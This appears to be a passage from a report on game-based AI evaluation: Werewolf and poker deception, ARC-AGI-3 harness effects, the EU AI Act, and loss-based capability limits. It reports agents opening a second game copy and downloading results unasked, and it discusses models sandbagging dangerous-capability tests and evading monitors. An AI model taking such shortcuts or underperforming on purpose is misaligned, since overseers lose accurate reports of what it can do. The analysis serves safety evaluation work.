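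Google DeepMind said Werewolf would also serve safety research. A model playing a villager has to detect manipulation, and a model playing a werewolf has to deceive, so researchers can study both abilities without the risks of real use. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places when the leaderboard opened.

A model that lies well as a werewolf in the game Werewolf can deceive when the rules require it. That doesn't show whether it would mislead a user who trusts it. The ability still matters, because a model that can't lie plausibly is less dangerous whatever its inclinations.

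Win rates are a poor measure even of ability, because they also depend on the other players. A model that wins 60% of its games as a werewolf against weak villagers and 30% against strong ones may be lying equally well in both cases. Votes are more informative. In a game with seven players, two of them werewolves, a villager who votes for another player at random before anyone is eliminated will pick a werewolf a third of the time. Comparing that rate with how often each model votes for a werewolf would separate its skill at detection from the luck of having good teammates.

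Poker involves less of what safety researchers mean by deception. In Game Arena's version, two models play no-limit Texas hold'em, where each player holds two hidden cards and may bet any amount they have. Good players bluff, but arithmetic determines how often they should. If a player bets the size of the pot, the opponent has to risk one unit to win two, so calling breaks even when one in three of those bets is a bluff. A program can bluff at that rate without modeling its opponent's beliefs.

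Luck is another problem in poker. Suppose one model is better by 0.1 chips per hand, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 15 chips. The expected lead would exceed the 95% margin of error only after about 86,000 hands, far more than spectators see in an exhibition match.

All three games have also been written about extensively, so models have strategy guides and discussions of them in their training data. Developers can also see from the public platform which games to train their models on. A higher place on the leaderboard is therefore evidence of skill at chess, poker or Werewolf, but only weak evidence of transfer. Pell made the same complaint about chess programs in 1992. The organisers could test for transfer by changing a rule just before play, for instance by giving one villager a power that no published version of Werewolf includes.

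Games may reveal more about a model's tendencies when the misconduct is not part of the rules. For example, Rodionov's agents on ARC-AGI-3 appear to have downloaded a record of results and opened a second copy of a game, although nobody had told them to. The only consequence was that some results were discarded. ARC Prize reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra tried to break out of the closed environment it played in.

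To study systematically whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, researchers would need a game with a tempting shortcut, a clear rule against taking it and a full log of the agent's actions. Even then, a toy game is easy to recognise as a test, so a model that obeys the rule there might still take a forbidden shortcut in a company's real computer system.

### Games as a check on elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A safety test with poor elicitation understates the danger. Games are an easy way to check for poor elicitation, because testers can try many harnesses on them without handling dangerous material.

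Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards once a model completes half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a new model completes 39% in the only setup the developer tests. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored about 39% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.4% when only the harness changed. If the cyberattack tasks depend on memory as much as the ARC-AGI-3 games do, the 39% is only a lower bound on what the new model can do, and it could complete far more than half of the tasks with a different harness.

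The gap between game scores with and without preserved reasoning cannot be used to correct scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, because the benefit of preserving reasoning depends on the task. It helps most in long tasks, where a model can otherwise lose its plan. It should matter a lot for an intrusion that takes hundreds of steps, but hardly at all for a single written question about a virus. The gap also varies with effort, and Astra's shrank from 60 points at medium effort to 36 at maximum effort.

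A small gap between two setups doesn't prove that either one elicits the model's full capability. A tester who had tried only OpenAI's two memory settings might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's limit on the public games was around 40%, but Zeng and colleagues got 95.4% from the same model with their harness.

According to OpenAI, ARC-AGI-3 and at least one earlier public benchmark produced surprisingly low scores because the testers' harness discarded the model's reasoning. In a safety test, the same mistake could hide a model's dangerous capabilities and lead to its release.

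A developer could use games to guard against this as follows:

1. Run the model on unfamiliar games in the setup planned for the safety test.
2. Run it again with retained reasoning, better notes, code tools and more reasoning effort, first separately and then together.
3. If any change raises the score substantially, repeat the dangerous-capability test with that change.
4. Improve the setup on the dangerous tasks themselves, since they may need tools that no game requires.
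5. Report every setup, and base the safety decision on the best result plus a margin for methods that nobody has tried yet.

The margin matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can keep improving the harness for years after the release. Frieder, for example, ran a compressed open model with OpenAI's Codex software and got one of the leading scores in the ARC Prize contest. If a better harness later reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can't withdraw the model.

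Elicitation is harder if a model underperforms deliberately. It might do badly on a biology test, for example, because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Games could help expose this because a model has less reason to hide its ability in a harmless puzzle. If it plans well in long games but loses track of simple plans in a dangerous-capability test, testers have a reason to investigate.

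That difference would not prove that the model is deliberately hiding an ability, since it may lack the relevant knowledge or refuse to help with dangerous tasks. Once developers use game scores to decide when to test further, a model with information about this policy has the same incentive to underperform in the games. Testers would also need other methods, such as briefly training the model on the task to see whether its performance improves sharply.

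### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. It defines these models partly by whether they display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to the idea of generality as breadth, but the Act sets no test for it. Its introductory text says only that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as significantly general.

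The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a criterion that is easier to apply. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

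The guidelines list models trained specifically to play chess or video games as examples that fall outside the definition. Such a model outputs moves rather than language or images, so it fails the second half of the criterion however much computation its training used. This makes sense for a chess program, but it is less clear how the Commission would treat a system that could learn any new game as quickly as a person. Playing a thousand very different games would show more breadth than some language models have, but a regulator might count them all as one task.

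The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it falls outside the definition if it does only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a model that does not meet it can still count if it is unusually general. Game results could serve as evidence in such borderline cases, but only alongside results from other kinds of task, because success at any number of games would not show that a model translates or summarises competently.

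Game tests could be more relevant to another part of the Act, which imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that level. Among other factors, it must consider the model's performance in evaluations, including its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", its autonomy and the tools it has access to.

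A test with hidden games measures this kind of adaptability more directly than a knowledge test does. The reference to tools also suggests that regulators should ask for results from more than one harness. But final scores alone don't show whether a model adapted to a game or had practised something similar, so a provider would also have to disclose what it knows about the model's training on related games.

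Tests of ability will likely matter more to regulators as computation becomes a poorer guide to ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms still allowed these models to advance the frontier.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of general ability that does not depend on games or any other benchmark. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of data. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text they have not seen. For a text of *N* pieces, the calculation is

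loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i), summed over the N pieces

perplexity = e^loss

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to piece *i* before seeing it. If a model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower values are better.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives OpenAI's figures for the loss: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to the appearance of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

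Under the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman soon supported the general idea. They want developers to agree on limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

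The reply from Anthropic came within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

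| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes from OpenAI's graph that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the progress in those years came after pretraining.

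Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Among open models whose underlying predictors were equally good, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the leading open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). A strict limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about. Companies that could improve their models only through later training would probably invest more in it, which would weaken the limit further.

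Kaplan's other two objections, summarised in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), concern incentives. A developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

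A limit based on game scores would avoid some of these problems but not others:

| Objection | Pretraining loss | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| It misses gains from reinforcement learning | Yes | No, because the finished model plays the games |
| A developer can cheaply make a model look weaker | Yes | Yes, by choosing a poor harness or low reasoning effort |
| It pushes developers towards riskier training | Yes | Possibly, towards abilities that the games don't test |
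| Companies' figures are hard to compare | Yes, because they use different data and units | Partly, because they can share the games but not always the harness |
| It comes too late to stop a training run | No | Usually |
| The scale runs out | Not so far | Yes, within months |

The objection that developers could make their models look weaker applies at least as strongly to games. Companies have had good reason to show their models at their best because leaderboards reward high scores, but a limit would give them a reason to aim for low scores. GPT-6 Astra could fall on either side of a 50% limit depending on the harness and the reasoning effort, so its developer could keep it under the limit without training it differently. An outside tester with access to the model and the freedom to improve the harness could prevent the most obvious abuse.

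Game scores can also misrank models, as loss did with GPT-4.5 and o3. In July 2026, a 20% limit on the official ARC-AGI-3 score would have blocked Claude Opus 5 and allowed GPT-5.6 Sol, although the dispute over Sol's test setup left the real gap between them unclear.

Reinforcement learning, which the figures on loss don't account for, raises a different problem for games. Game benchmarks encourage it because each game is a ready-made training environment with an automatic reward. If faulty environments can teach models bad habits, developers who build thousands of games to raise their leaderboard scores may run the risk that worries Kaplan, even without any limit on pretraining.

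Neither ARC-AGI-3 scores nor loss makes it obvious where to set a limit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has the equal steps that degrees of temperature have. ARC-AGI-3, for example, squares efficiency in its scoring, so an agent that solves every level can go from 25% to 36% by using 17% fewer actions, but from 89% to 100% by using only 6% fewer. Loss has smoother units, but nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at a loss of 0.8.

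According to Faisal, Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: a score for the finished model's general capability, the results of direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's share of research and to progress in monitoring.

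Hidden games could be one of many benchmarks in the general capability score, provided that new ones keep arriving. They could also be a safe place to practise testing monitors, for example by checking whether a monitor detects an agent opening a second copy of its game. They have less to offer for AI research at present. ARC Prize is still exploring how a benchmark could evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.
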